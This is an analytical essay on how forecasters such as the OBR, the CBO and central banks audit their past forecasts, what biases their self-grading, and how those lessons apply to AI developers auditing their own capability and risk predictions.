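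The shock explains even less of the error in the March 2024 forecast. Forecasting differences, which most directly reflect the OBR's own work, are the largest item at £40 billion. Staff overestimated corporation tax by £9 billion for reasons other than the economy, with the shortfall concentrated among small companies. They also expected too much income tax from people who file their own returns. On spending, they underestimated accounting adjustments by £9 billion and spending that local authorities finance themselves by £4 billion.

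The £40 billion is only a rough measure of bad forecasting, however. Statisticians later heavily revised the figures for local government spending, so part of the gap comes from faulty data. The total also includes any cost of tax cuts beyond what the government first estimated. For some taxes, the OBR could not calculate the effect of the economy in detail, so it assumed that receipts grow 1.1% for every 1% of growth in the cash size of the economy. If that ratio is wrong, the OBR has attributed some of its models' errors to the economy, or the reverse.

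Errors attributed to "economic factors" can reflect the forecaster's judgment as well as bad luck. In March 2023, a year after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the OBR forecast that inflation would average 0.9% in 2024. The median outside forecast was 2.4%, and actual inflation was 2.5%. The OBR points out that energy prices were very volatile in early 2023, so outsiders may have based their forecasts on different prices. But it accepts that it underestimated how long inflation would last.

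The outside forecasters did no better than the OBR on borrowing. After adjusting for later changes in classification and GDP, their two-year-ahead forecast was 2.7% of GDP and the OBR's was 2.9%. Actual borrowing was 5.2%. Forecasting inflation well was evidently not enough to forecast borrowing well, which fits the small or negative contribution of economic factors in the table.

### Who is to blame when the policy changes?

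The OBR's forecasts are conditional on the government's stated policy, although changes in policy are "the rule rather than the exception". Successive governments have frozen fuel duty, for example. The OBR has to leave the next freeze out of its forecast even if it expects one, so each new freeze lowers receipts relative to the forecast.

The OBR can therefore predict correctly what would happen under the announced plans and still give a poor guide to future borrowing. Ministers are then partly to blame, because they announced plans that they or their successors did not keep. ICAEW's *Chart of the week* (2026) notes that the March 2024 forecast accompanied a budget that the government presented a few months before a general election. The new government increased departmental spending substantially in October 2024.

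That month the OBR published a special review of how it had forecast departments' budgets in March. The review's recommendations concerned the information the OBR receives from the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, about pressures on those budgets. The OBR and the Treasury have since developed a forecast of total public sector pay, which the OBR began using in November 2025. An audit can therefore find weaknesses in the information a forecaster receives as well as in how the forecaster uses it.

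An AI developer would act as both the OBR, by making the forecast, and the government, by setting the plans the forecast depends on. If it changed its training plans or safeguards afterwards, it could attribute a bad forecast to that change. An auditor could test that explanation only with a dated record of the original plan.

### How an error becomes a change to a model

The OBR publishes a database of its budget models alongside the report, listing the faults it has found and the work it plans. It publishes a similar database for its economic models. When setting priorities for the budget models, staff focus on the forecasting differences, because better models could reduce these but not the differences caused by policy changes.

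Several model changes can be traced to specific forecast errors. Staff had repeatedly overestimated revenue from alcohol and tobacco, which they attributed to people drinking and smoking less than expected. In November 2025 they lowered the forecast's consumption trends and assumed that buyers of hand-rolling tobacco respond more strongly to price. They had also overestimated tax on savings income for 2022-23 and underestimated it for 2023-24. This suggested that higher interest rates take longer to affect tax bills than the model assumed, so the new version gives some weight to the previous year's interest rate.

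The OBR had to correct its inflation forecast more fundamentally. In March 2022 it assumed that second-round effects, such as higher wage demands, would add 25% to the direct effect of higher energy prices on inflation. A year later it looked back and concluded that the figure was closer to 50%. It has changed the assumption, which matters again in 2026 because conflict in the Middle East has raised energy prices.

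The OBR also still tends to underestimate revenue from insurance premium tax, a bias it found by comparing several years of forecasts. In both 2023-24 and 2024-25, it expected departments to leave more of their investment budgets unspent than they did. The second year's error is more embarrassing, although the OBR made its March 2024 forecast before it published its findings on 2023-24. It is now reviewing how it forecasts both items, and readers can check in next year's database whether it has done so.

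### The OBR grades itself

The OBR is independent of the government that uses its forecasts, but its staff both make the forecasts and judge them. This arrangement removes a minister's reason to hide an optimistic forecast, but the forecasters still want to look competent. The Treasury receives a final copy of the evaluation two working days before publication, which gives it little time to press for changes.

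A dispute about fiscal multipliers shows why an outside grader might help. A fiscal multiplier, as the OBR uses the term, measures how much a government's tax and spending decisions raise demand. The OBR starts by assuming that an extra £1 of day-to-day departmental spending adds 45p to demand in the first year, that an extra £1 of public investment adds £1, and that both effects fade to zero by the end of the forecast. Critics, including the think tank New Economics Foundation, argued that the multipliers applied to the October 2024 budget were too low and faded too quickly.

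OBR staff examined the complaint themselves. They had forecast 2% economic growth in 2025, and the economy grew by 1.4%. Larger multipliers would have raised the forecast and made the error bigger, so they concluded that the multipliers were probably not too low. That reasoning is sound if the rest of the forecast was right, but American trade policy and a shutdown at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover may also have held growth back. If so, the budget may have raised growth by more than the OBR had assumed. The OBR concedes that one year of data cannot settle the question and plans to return to it. One year of data also cannot show whether the effects fade too quickly.

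Outsiders examine the OBR from time to time. The economist Laura van Geest completed an external review in February 2025 and recommended, among other things, that the OBR make uncertainty more explicit. The OBR is responding by expanding its use of alternative scenarios. It also intends to publish an article explaining its inflation forecast. Partly in response to the review, it has published a list of questions it would like researched further. Such a review can change how an organisation works, but it does not replace an independent grade for each year's forecast.

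Another outside investigation concerned security rather than accuracy. On 26 November 2025, people obtained the OBR's forecast before the government had presented its budget, because the OBR had misconfigured its website. According to the OBR's annual report, the non-executive members of its oversight board led a rapid inquiry, and the National Cyber Security Centre then examined earlier publications. The OBR had to apologise to the government and Parliament. Secure storage would matter at least as much to an AI developer that kept sealed forecasts for later grading.

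### The American method: adjust first, then compare

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for the US Congress, also reviews the accuracy of its own projections. It treats later policy differently from the OBR. Each winter it reviews its projections for the fiscal year that has just ended, after removing the effects of legislation passed since they were made, as its director explained to a House committee in *The Accuracy of CBO's Recent Baseline Projections* (Swagel, 2024). For *The Accuracy of CBO's Baseline Estimates for Fiscal Year 2019* (CBO, 2019), staff updated the old projection to include the new laws before comparing it with the actual results.

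If the OBR removed later policy changes in the same way, the error for 2024-25 would shrink from £66 billion to about £13 billion in its March 2023 forecast, and from £65 billion to £40 billion in its March 2024 forecast. The older forecast would then look three times as accurate as the newer one, because its errors on the economy happened to offset its forecasting differences. The adjustment is useful for judging the forecaster, but readers still need to see each part of the error separately to understand what went wrong.

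Removing the effects of legislation from a forecast error also leaves in the effects of policies that a government changes without legislation. In 2025 the Trump administration raised tariffs by executive action, and the CBO's convention counts the resulting revenue as part of the forecast error. *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025* (CBO, 2026) puts the overestimate of the deficit at 0.7% of GDP, or 0.3% when customs duties are excluded. The CBO acknowledges that the second calculation is simplified, because tariffs also affect income and corporation taxes. Publishing both figures lets readers decide whether a forecaster should have predicted the tariffs.

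The year before, the error went the other way. *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2024* (CBO, 2025) reports that the projected deficit was too low by 1.1% of GDP and that spending exceeded the projection by 6%. These opposite errors don't suggest a bias, but two years are too few to rule one out.

### The European rule on persistent bias

EU law is stricter than British law about who evaluates forecasts. The directive on budgetary frameworks, as amended in April 2024 and reproduced by Lawplayer, requires regular evaluation of past economic and budget forecasts by a body that is independent of the fiscal authorities and did not produce the forecasts. The results must be public, and forecasters must take them into account. If the evaluation finds a significant bias in the economic forecasts over at least four consecutive years, the country "shall take the necessary action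 and make it public".

An arrangement like the OBR's would not satisfy this rule, although Britain has left the EU and does not have to follow it. The rule also has a large gap, because evaluators must examine both economic and budget forecasts, but only bias in the economic forecasts triggers the duty to act. A ministry could predict growth perfectly, underestimate its spending every year and never have to correct anything. Most of the error in Britain's borrowing forecast for 2024-25 came from sources outside the economic forecast.

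The provision also does not define a significant bias or specify which action is necessary. The direction of the errors alone would be a weak test, because four independent errors have a one in eight chance of being all too high or all too low. An evaluator therefore also has to consider the size of the errors, using statistical tests like the Bank of England's.

The Austrian Institute of Economic Research produces the economic forecast for Austria's budget, and a separate Fiscal Advisory Council evaluates it. In November 2024 the council published its assessment of economic and budget forecasts from 2005 to 2023. It found no systematic bias in the institute's or the finance ministry's forecasts, according to the European Commission's country fact sheets. In France, a 2021 law requires the High Council of Public Finance to give an opinion on the accuracy of the government's forecasts at least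 once every four years. Its staff compared two decades of forecasts with the actual results, and the council published its opinion in April 2025.

Finland requires its finance ministry to take corrective action if the National Audit Office reports a significant bias in the ministry's forecasts. But the European Commission's accounts of Austria, Finland, France and Spain describe no case in which a finding of bias forced a ministry to change its forecasts. The duty to evaluate forecasts has produced audits in these countries, but a duty to correct them seems to have been used rarely or never.

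In Belgium, a 2018 royal decree gave the task of evaluating forecasts to a section of the High Council of Finance, which has never carried it out. The section complains that nobody has defined the task properly. It also has the equivalent of two full-time staff, although the decree provided for a secretariat of ten. The Federal Planning Bureau, which produces the economic forecasts, reviews them itself every three years and submits the results to a scientific committee.

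In October 2025 the fiscal councils of Croatia, Estonia and Hungary reported that they did not evaluate past forecasts. EU countries had until 31 December 2025 to put the amended directive into national law. When the EU IFIs, the network of Europe's fiscal councils, asked its members about their country's progress on this, 11 were satisfied, 12 considered it insufficient and two saw none.

Outside bodies can help check forecasts for bias when a national evaluator has too few staff to do so. In June 2025 the secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, which advises the European Commission, presented a Forecast Tracker that measures the accuracy of official economic projections. The tracker can reveal a bias, but explaining it may still require access to the ministry's models and assumptions.

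## Does publishing forecast errors make a forecaster more accurate or more trusted?

Publishing forecast errors might make a central bank's or fiscal council's later forecasts more accurate, make them less biased, or lead people to rely on them more. Each of these can happen without the others. A ministry that forecasts growth one percentage point too high on average can remove this bias by subtracting a point, but it can still fail to predict recessions. A forecaster can also win trust by publishing a flattering record without improving its forecasts.

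The evidence on bias is the most extensive, but it is mainly about independent fiscal bodies, which do much more than publish past errors. Experiments have tested the effect on trust more directly, and there is very little evidence on accuracy.

### Accuracy

The Bank of England and the Office for Budget Responsibility have both changed their models after studying their errors. Bank staff also now check more often for changes in the economy's capacity to supply goods and services. These changes did not necessarily make later forecasts more accurate.

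Smaller errors in the Bank's next audit would not prove that it had learned either, because the errors of 2022 were so large that later ones would probably be smaller even if staff changed nothing. A fairer test is whether the Bank extends its small lead over outside forecasters. If it did so over several years, that would be some evidence that it had learned more than they had.

Coroneo argues that formal evaluation helps forecasters find where they can improve, and that staff should record why they overrode a model so they can later check whether their judgement helped. But Coroneo also gives reasons to expect modest gains. Simple forecasts are often hard to beat consistently, and economic relationships change, so a correction that would have fixed the errors of 2022 may be wrong by 2027.

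Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019), in *Independent fiscal councils*, come closer to measuring an effect. They compared the errors in official forecasts from each of 27 EU countries in years with and without an active fiscal council, allowing for shocks that hit every country at once. With a council, the typical error in forecasts of the primary balance (the budget balance before interest payments) was smaller by about 1.1% of GDP, or around two thirds of the average error. The true effect could be close to zero or more than 2% of GDP.

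Growth forecasts did not become detectably more accurate. Beetsma and colleagues suggest that competition could explain why fiscal councils seem to matter more for budget forecasts. Many organisations forecast growth, so a ministry whose forecast is far from the others stands out. Few outsiders know enough about a government's finances to forecast its budget, and a council can challenge the government's monopoly on those forecasts.

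None of this establishes that published evaluations helped, because the councils counted as active in the comparison include some that don't review their past forecasts.

### Bias

Growth in EU countries was on average about one percentage point lower than their governments had forecast three years earlier, according to the European finance network SUERF's *optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes*.

*Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) examines budget forecasts from 17 European countries, mostly between 1999 and 2011. Governments overestimated their budget balances by 0.5% of GDP one year ahead and by 2.4% three years ahead. The bias was worst where an honest forecast would have been embarrassing. Euro countries have promised to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. Before the financial crisis, only one of their two-year-ahead forecasts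 showed a deficit above this limit, although actual deficits often exceeded it. Among governments already over the limit, those in the euro made forecasts for the following year that were more optimistic than those of non-euro governments by over 1.7% of GDP.

For 15 of the countries, Frankel and Schreger also checked whether an independent fiscal body made its own budget forecasts. They report that such a body reduced over-optimism in euro members by over 2% of GDP, but this figure measures how much more these bodies seemed to help inside the euro area than outside it. Outside it, countries with such a body were about 1% of GDP more over-optimistic than countries without one. For two euro members with balanced budgets and normal output, the same estimates imply that the one with an independent body would be less over-optimistic by about 1.3% of GDP one year ahead and 1.5% two years ahead.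 Among euro members already over the deficit limit, the difference was larger, at 2.7% and 2.8%.

No EU government had a legal duty to use the independent forecasts. If they made a difference, it was probably because a minister's optimistic forecast looked worse next to an independent one. That would be an effect of publishing a rival forecast, not of publishing past errors.

The study's main weakness is that it compares different countries. Frankel and Schreger warn that a country that values honest forecasts may be both less inclined to distort them and more inclined to set up an independent body. They also had to assume that each body had done the same work since its founding, because their database did not record changes in the bodies' tasks.

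Beetsma and colleagues reduce the first problem by comparing each country with itself over time, which removes lasting national habits. The effect on bias then becomes much less certain. Budget forecasts were less optimistic by 0.7% of GDP when a country had a council, but the standard error was 0.5, so chance could explain the difference. For councils that had existed for at least two years, the estimate was 0.6% and was significant only at the lenient 10% level. Even this method cannot rule out that a debt crisis leads a government to create a council and forecast more cautiously at the same time.

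In the same study, countries with stronger budget rules tended to publish more optimistic budget forecasts, perhaps because a government under a strict rule has more reason to predict that it will comply.

Independence may also help less than one would hope. Merola and Pérez (2012), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, compared deficit forecasts for 15 EU countries from 1999 to 2007 by the governments, the European Commission and the OECD. Overall, the two outside organisations did no better than the governments. In election years, actual deficits exceeded the forecasts by an extra 0.44% of GDP on average. The outside organisations were less prone to this error than the governments, but they still made it.

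Merola and Pérez explain this with a model in which an outsider's error has three parts: ordinary technical error, missing information and political bias inherited from the government. Suppose a government forecasts a deficit of 2% of GDP and an outside economist calculates 4%. The government may know about a spending cut it has not announced, or it may be trying to look good before an election. If the economist compromises on 3%, the forecast absorbs half of the government's inside knowledge or half of its bias, depending on which explains the gap. Ignoring the government's forecast would avoid the bias but also lose the inside knowledge.

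The study covers only nine fairly calm years, and the two organisations were not fully independent because they belong to their member governments. The problem is also worse for a rival forecaster than for an auditor, because an auditor can measure the bias without inside information once the deficit is known.

These studies do not show whether the bias is smaller because of independence or because of the kind of country that adopts it. They suggest that making errors visible does little on its own to reduce the bias. The governments published their forecasts and budget results, so anyone could calculate the errors. Economists had documented the optimism in EU forecasts by 2006, and it continued afterwards. It might have been worse if nobody had been checking, but none of the three studies compares countries that published evaluations with countries that kept them private.

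### Trust

In *Building Central Bank Credibility*, McMahon and Rholes (2024) tested how a forecaster's record affects people's willingness to use its forecasts. They recruited Americans online and showed them three years of a hypothetical central bank's quarterly inflation forecasts alongside actual inflation. Participants forecast the next quarter's inflation, then saw the bank's forecast and could revise their own. They earned more money for more accurate answers.

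The experimenters measured trust as the weight that people gave to the bank's forecast:

weight = (revised forecast − first forecast) / (bank's forecast − first forecast).

If someone first forecast 3%, then moved to 2.4% after seeing the bank's forecast of 2%, they gave the bank's forecast a weight of 60%. An ideally rational person would give it a weight of β/(α + β), where β is the precision of the bank's forecasts and α is the precision of their own. If the bank's forecasts are twice as precise, that weight is two thirds.

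The bank's record varied as follows. The errors are yearly averages in percentage points, ignoring their direction.

| Bank's record | Error, year 1 | Error, year 2 | Error, year 3 | Weight given to its next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accurate | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 71% |
| Always mediocre | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 59% |
| Always poor | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 47% |
| Improving | 1.71 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 64% |
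| Deteriorating | 0.13 | 0.65 | 1.71 | 11% |

Accuracy mattered, but less than it should have. Participants gave the most accurate banks too little weight and treated banks with average errors of 0.36, 0.60 and 0.83 points almost alike. The timing of errors mattered far more. The improving and deteriorating banks made errors of the same size in the opposite order, yet the deteriorating bank lost nearly all its influence. Participants trusted it less than the bank that had been inaccurate throughout. The result was similar when the bank had overestimated inflation and when participants forecast average inflation over three years.

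McMahon and Rholes conclude that a bank loses credibility faster than it can rebuild it. That may be true, but recovery in the experiment was not especially slow. After two years of improvement, the bank had almost as much influence as one that had always been accurate.

Another version of the experiment tested whether a bank with a bad recent record could regain trust by explaining itself. Participants saw the deteriorating record along with a written message. A message that admitted the bank had underestimated inflation and said it expected inflation to fall raised the weight by 30 percentage points, compared with a neutral text about central banking. Messages that also blamed the pandemic or admitted that the bank had kept interest rates "too low for too long" raised it by 21 to 28 points, and the source of the error made no clear difference. According to the paper's introduction, admitting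 to worse forecasts than other institutions wiped out the gain, but the paper's regression results show gains of 21 and 23 points for those messages.

This is encouraging for an organisation that wants to admit mistakes. However, every message that admitted an error also gave an outlook for inflation, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The neutral text also appears to have lowered the weight compared with no text, which makes the other messages look better. And participants were judging a hypothetical bank whose errors had done them no harm outside the experiment.

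Bulutay (2024), in *Better than Perceived*, surveyed people about the European Central Bank (ECB) during a burst of inflation. The first of two experiments ran in September 2022 in the German central bank's household survey, with a final sample of 4,863 people. Some of them guessed the average error of the ECB's inflation forecasts from 2001 to 2021. Only 13.5% chose the correct range, less than one percentage point. Another 21% guessed three points or more, although the largest single error had been 2.3 points.

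Bulutay randomly chose who would learn the true average. Compared with people who saw only the bank's latest forecast, those who also saw its record trusted the bank more, expected lower inflation and were less uncertain about it. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing the effect of publishing forecast errors. But the record ended in 2021, before euro-area inflation reached 9.1% in August 2022, so it left out the errors that people were most likely to be angry about. The study is good evidence that a central bank gains trust by publicising a record that is better than people expect, but much weaker evidence that publicising a bad record would do the same.

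The second experiment, a year later, gives some reason for doubt. People who learned the European Central Bank's inflation forecast rated the bank as more honest and its inflation target as more credible. When they also learned the current inflation rate, the gain disappeared. Inflation was already below the 6.3% that the bank had forecast for a year ahead, so the comparison may have made the bank's forecasts look inaccurate, though the experiment did not test this explanation directly.

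The survey also suggests that trust depends on the direction of the error people expect. People who thought the European Central Bank would underestimate inflation trusted it about a quarter of a standard deviation less than people who expected an accurate forecast. Trust was not significantly lower among those who thought it would overestimate inflation.

Being open about uncertainty can also reduce a forecaster's influence. In a laboratory experiment by Rholes and Petersen, a central bank's forecasts lost credibility when it published the uncertainty around them. AI developers could face the same problem if they replaced confident statements with probabilities, even though auditors need probabilities to check calibration.

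Investors may respond to a track record too. McMahon and Rholes examined 72 Bank of England inflation reports from 1997 to 2015 and measured how much British government bond yields moved in the 24 hours around each one. Yields moved more when the Bank's recent forecasts had been better than its average. For one-year bonds, the extra movement was nearly twice as large after a run of three good quarters as after one, but only the three-quarter result was clear.

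The sample contained only 29 cases of three good quarters in a row. A larger movement in yields also does not prove that investors trusted the Bank more, since they may have read its report closely for some other reason. McMahon and Rholes note that an earlier survey-based study by Hubert found that forecast accuracy did not explain the influence of central bank forecasts on private ones.

The Bank gave critics new material when it published its own errors in January 2026. The British newspaper Eastern Eye ran the headline *Bank of England admits years of 'repeatedly wrong' inflation forecasts*, although the Bank's phrase, which the article also quotes, was "repeatedly too low". According to Eastern Eye, the admission added to criticism that the governor, Andrew Bailey, and other officials had reacted too slowly to rising energy costs. The article left out the Bank's finding that no rival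 method would have done better over the decade.

One article captures only a first reaction, so it cannot show whether the admission later increased trust in the Bank. Surveys that asked the same questions before and after January 2026 could show a change in trust, but it would be hard to attribute it to the audit, because inflation and mortgage rates probably affect people's opinion of the Bank much more than a technical report does.

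### What carries over to AI companies

Frontier developers know much more about their coming models than anyone else, just as governments know more about their budgets. The fiscal studies therefore suggest that independent forecasts would be most useful for things only the developer can observe, such as the abilities of unreleased models. They also suggest that outsiders who rely on the company's data may adopt some of its assumptions. This is a reason for an auditor to compare old predictions with results, as well as make new ones with the company's help.

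Capability thresholds closely resemble the 3% deficit limit. A developer that must pay for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a threshold has a reason to forecast that the model will fall just short. European governments kept making similarly convenient forecasts even though their errors were public, and there is no obvious reason why public errors would do more to change AI companies' forecasts.

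Recent errors would probably weigh heavily on trust in AI developers as well. A developer that had forecast well for years could lose most of its credibility after one serious misjudgement. It would then be most tempted to postpone its audit after such an error, which is when the public would most need to read it.

Other findings depend on conditions that AI companies lack. Participants in the experiment saw twelve forecasts and twelve undisputed results. A developer that trained two major models a year would need six years to build a record that long, and by then the earliest entries would describe obsolete methods. Its tests may also saturate before a forecast comes due.

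Central banks and finance ministries have public duties that make it hard for them to stop forecasting, and in the experiments the bank had to forecast. But an AI company embarrassed by its errors can publish less, so a voluntary audit might leave the public with less information than before.

Trust also serves a different purpose for central banks than for AI developers. A central bank wants people to adopt its inflation forecast because their expectations affect inflation itself. In McMahon and Rholes's economic model, inflation lasted longer after a shock when households gave the bank's forecast a weight of 33% rather than 80%. More trust in an AI developer is useful only if the company deserves it. An audit that revealed poor forecasts and made regulators more sceptical of the company's safety claims would have succeeded.

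None of these studies separates the effect of publishing an evaluation from the effects of accuracy and independence. McMahon and Rholes varied the forecasting record, and the fiscal studies compared institutions. Bulutay varied who saw a real record and measured how readers responded, but did not measure whether forecasters became more careful.

An AI developer could test whether its staff forecast more accurately when they expect publication. Staff might make 200 similar forecasts, knowing in advance which randomly chosen half the company would publish with the results. The company would later compare the accuracy of the two halves. This comparison would measure only the effect of the extra care people take when they expect publicity. It would miss most of what they learn from their errors, because they could apply those lessons to both halves.

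## Why might a developer grade its own predictions too kindly?

An AI developer that audits its predictions is judging its own work, and it knows that investors, staff and regulators will read the results. Central banks have long been in a similar position, because they employ many of the economists who study whether the banks' policies work.

### Central banks studying their own policy

After the 2008 financial crisis, several central banks created money to buy bonds, a policy called quantitative easing (QE). They hoped to lower long-term interest rates and so raise output and inflation. In *Fifty shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021) compared central bank economists' and academics' findings on its effects, using 54 studies of the US, Britain and the euro area. Two teams separately recorded each study's main estimates, then resolved their differences.

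| | Studies with a central bank author | Studies without one |
|---|---|---|
| Peak effect on output, average | +1.75% | +1.00% |
| Peak effect on output, median | +1.53% | +1.00% |
| Peak effect on prices, average | +1.79% | +0.54% |
| Peak effect on prices, median | +1.17% | +0.40% |
| Share finding a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |

Fabo and colleagues scaled every programme to 1% of GDP and still found an average effect on output of 0.28% in studies with a central bank author, compared with 0.11% in the others. The gap therefore isn't simply due to central bank economists studying bigger programmes. It was about the same among published papers alone, so a difference in the studies' quality probably doesn't explain it either.

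Promotion is one possible motive. Among 27 central bank authors whose careers Fabo and colleagues could follow, those who had reported larger effects on output had better career outcomes afterwards. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a gain of about half a rank, where one rank is, for example, the step from economist to senior economist. The sample is small, and the link is no longer significant when it is expanded to include authors with no recorded career change within five years. Devotion to the bank could also explain the link, if devoted economists both report larger effects and earn promotion by working harder.

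Managers have other ways to influence research. Of 24 central banks that answered a survey, 21 said managers at least sometimes review papers before release, and nine said managers review every paper. The leaders of Germany's Bundesbank publicly opposed QE, and its researchers' estimates of the peak effect on output were on average 0.88 percentage points lower than academics', though that comparison rests on only two studies.

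The central bank economists may still be right, since nobody knows the true effect of QE and the academics' estimates may be too low. People who believe in such policies may also be more likely to work at a central bank. Fabo and colleagues found no sign that central bank economists favoured their own bank's programme over another bank's, though few studies covered more than one country. Shared beliefs may therefore matter as much as loyalty to an employer.

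Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, question whether the gap in the estimates is real. The original analysis used ordinary regression, which squares each error, so a few extreme studies can strongly affect the result. The most extreme estimates all came from studies with a high share of central bank authors. Weale and Wieladek used median regression, which is less sensitive to extreme values. For a programme worth 1% of GDP, the gap in the peak effect on output shrank from 0.16 to 0.06 percentage points, and chance could easily explain the remaining gap. They agree that central bank economists used more positive language and that favourable findings were associated with better careers. Weale and Wieladek had both worked at the Bank of England, and three of the 54 studies were by one or both of them.

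Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023) replied, in a paper also called *Fifty shades of QE*, that the extreme studies should get their full weight because they were influential. Other researchers had cited two of them 741 and 316 times, and senior central bankers, including Ben Bernanke and Huw Pill, had referred to such studies in speeches. A further analysis found a positive gap among low, medium and high estimates, but it was mostly not significant.

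Weale and Wieladek's method is the better guide to whether a typical central bank study is too favourable, because influential studies are not necessarily more accurate. By that method, the evidence of a favourable bias is weak. But the public mostly hears about the prominent studies, which gave the most favourable results. A self-audit could mislead in the same way if a company publicised its best results, even if its staff graded most predictions fairly.

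### How unequal costs bias an honest forecast

A sincere forecaster can also produce biased forecasts. Suppose that each point by which a forecast is too high costs three times as much as each point by which it is too low. Let p be the probability that the outturn will be below the forecast. If the forecaster raises the forecast by a small amount d, the cost rises by 3d when the outturn is below it and falls by d when the outturn is above it. The expected change in cost is

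3d × p − d × (1 − p) = d × (4p − 1).

This is negative when p is less than 1/4, so raising the forecast saves money until p reaches 1/4 and loses money after that. The best forecast is therefore the 25th percentile, the value that the actual result has a 25% chance of falling below. With equal costs, the same steps lead to the median. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general rule that connects each ratio of costs to a percentile.

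For example, a developer's staff might think that their next model's score on a hacking test is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40% and 80%. If they forecast the median, 60%, they have an even chance of being too high or too low, by 10 points on average either way. At a cost of 3 for each point too high and 1 for each point too low, the expected cost is

½ × 10 × 3 + ½ × 10 × 1 = 20.

If they forecast the 25th percentile, 50%, it falls to

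¼ × 5 × 3 + ¾ × 15 × 1 = 15.

The staff could choose 50% in good faith, but over many such forecasts the actual result would be higher three times out of four, and the average error would be +10 points.

This calculation counts only the forecaster's own losses. A developer that forecasts too high a score may pay for safeguards that the model did not need. If it forecasts too low, much of the harm may fall on other people, and the company will count that harm only if it cares about them or is legally liable. Suppose forecasting too low causes three times as much loss as forecasting too high when everyone's losses are counted. The best forecast from the same beliefs is then the 75th percentile, which is 70%. If the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards at 65%, it would prepare them after a forecast of 70% but not after one of 50%.

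The US Federal Reserve's long-standing bias in forecasting inflation may have arisen because it considered errors in one direction worse than errors in the other. *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts* (Capistrán Carmona, 2005) found that Fed staff forecast too little inflation before Paul Volcker became chair in 1979 and too much afterwards, by about half a percentage point. The later bias would make sense if the Fed considered forecasting too low four times as bad as forecasting too high, and the earlier one if it considered forecasting too low only a third as bad. After allowing for these ratios, Capistrán Carmona could not reject the hypothesis that the Fed had used its information efficiently.

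A forecaster can excuse almost any steady bias by claiming that errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other by a suitable ratio. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) shows that the usual tests are poor at distinguishing a forecaster who reasons badly from one who weighs errors this way, so they can't settle which explanation is right.

Gneiting proposes telling forecasters beforehand either how their errors will be scored or which number to report, such as the median. An AI developer could publish the median together with the 25th and 75th percentiles. It could still prepare for the 75th percentile out of caution, but an auditor would know what each published number represented.

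### How concern for reputation distorts forecasts

Even forecasters who want a reputation for accuracy may not report what they really believe. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show why in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. In their model, the forecaster shares some information with the public and also has private evidence. The public wants to know how good that evidence is, because good private evidence makes the forecaster worth listening to.

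Forecasters can look better informed by moving their forecasts towards what everyone already believes. Suppose everyone expects a model to score 50% on a test, but a forecaster's private evidence alone suggests 70%. If the shared expectation and the private evidence are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 60%. A public that expects honesty will infer from this forecast that the private evidence suggested 70%. But the forecaster expects the score to be about 60%, which would make that evidence look wrong by 10 points. If the forecaster instead predicts 55%, the public will infer that the evidence suggested 60%, which is about the score the forecaster expects.

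If the public comes to expect this, the forecaster's desire to look like a good forecaster makes the forecasts less informative. In a simple version of the model, the forecaster can credibly tell the public only whether the private evidence is above or below the common expectation, not by how much.

Competition instead encourages forecasters to exaggerate. When only the most accurate of many forecasters wins a prize, a forecast close to the consensus is unattractive because many others will also be right if it is. With the numbers above, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula gives a forecast of about 62.4% instead of the honest 60%. The empirical studies they cite fit exaggeration better than caution. Forecasters who know they are unusually talented also have a reason to exaggerate, because good private evidence should often lead them away from the consensus.

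*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines the two motives and finds that forecasters are honest only when the motives exactly balance. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani) tests the reputational theory in a laboratory. People reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, but some of their other behaviour did not fit it.

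In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, concern about reputation no longer distorts forecasts if the public commits beforehand to judging forecasters only by the size of their errors, because their best strategy is then to report their honest forecast. This is a good reason to set the grading rule before a developer makes its predictions and keep it even if critics later think of a cleverer one.

### The pressures on an AI developer

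High forecasts of capability help a developer attract investors, as well as staff who want to work on the most powerful models. Low estimates of risk help it avoid costly safeguards, delayed releases and regulation. A company can get both benefits by predicting that a model will have great scientific ability while doubting that it would be much use to someone making a weapon.

Concern for reputation could pull capability forecasts back towards the public trend. A company whose private tests suggest that progress is speeding up may still forecast only slightly above the old trend, because a bold forecast would look more foolish if the tests turned out to be wrong. Such caution would hide an acceleration just when outsiders most need to hear about it. A company competing for attention may instead prefer a strikingly early date. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to predict, and an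 auditor should test forecasts of capability and of risk separately.

Capability thresholds also give developers a reason to estimate just below them, as the euro area's deficit limit does for governments. Anthropic estimated that AI's effect on its research speed was just below its twofold threshold. That estimate may have been honest, and one estimate isn't enough to infer a motive. A long series of estimates clustered just below the threshold, like euro governments' deficit forecasts, would be more suspicious, but too few AI models have come close to a threshold to test for this.

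Developers do not always choose the less burdensome conclusion. For example, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High as a precaution. Anthropic likewise treated Claude Opus 4 as a model that might have dangerous biological abilities (Stein-Perlman, 2025, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*).

### Five ways to misgrade, and a safeguard for each

A developer can make its record look better by choosing which predictions to grade. If it makes 20 predictions, gets 10 right and grades only those 10, it can publish a perfect record in which every grade is accurate. Fabo and colleagues quote a 2006 evaluation's criticism that the World Bank gave great prominence to internal research that supported its positions and ignored research that did not. The safeguard is to give an outsider a dated copy of every prediction before anyone knows the results, and then to grade all of them,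 including those the company has abandoned.

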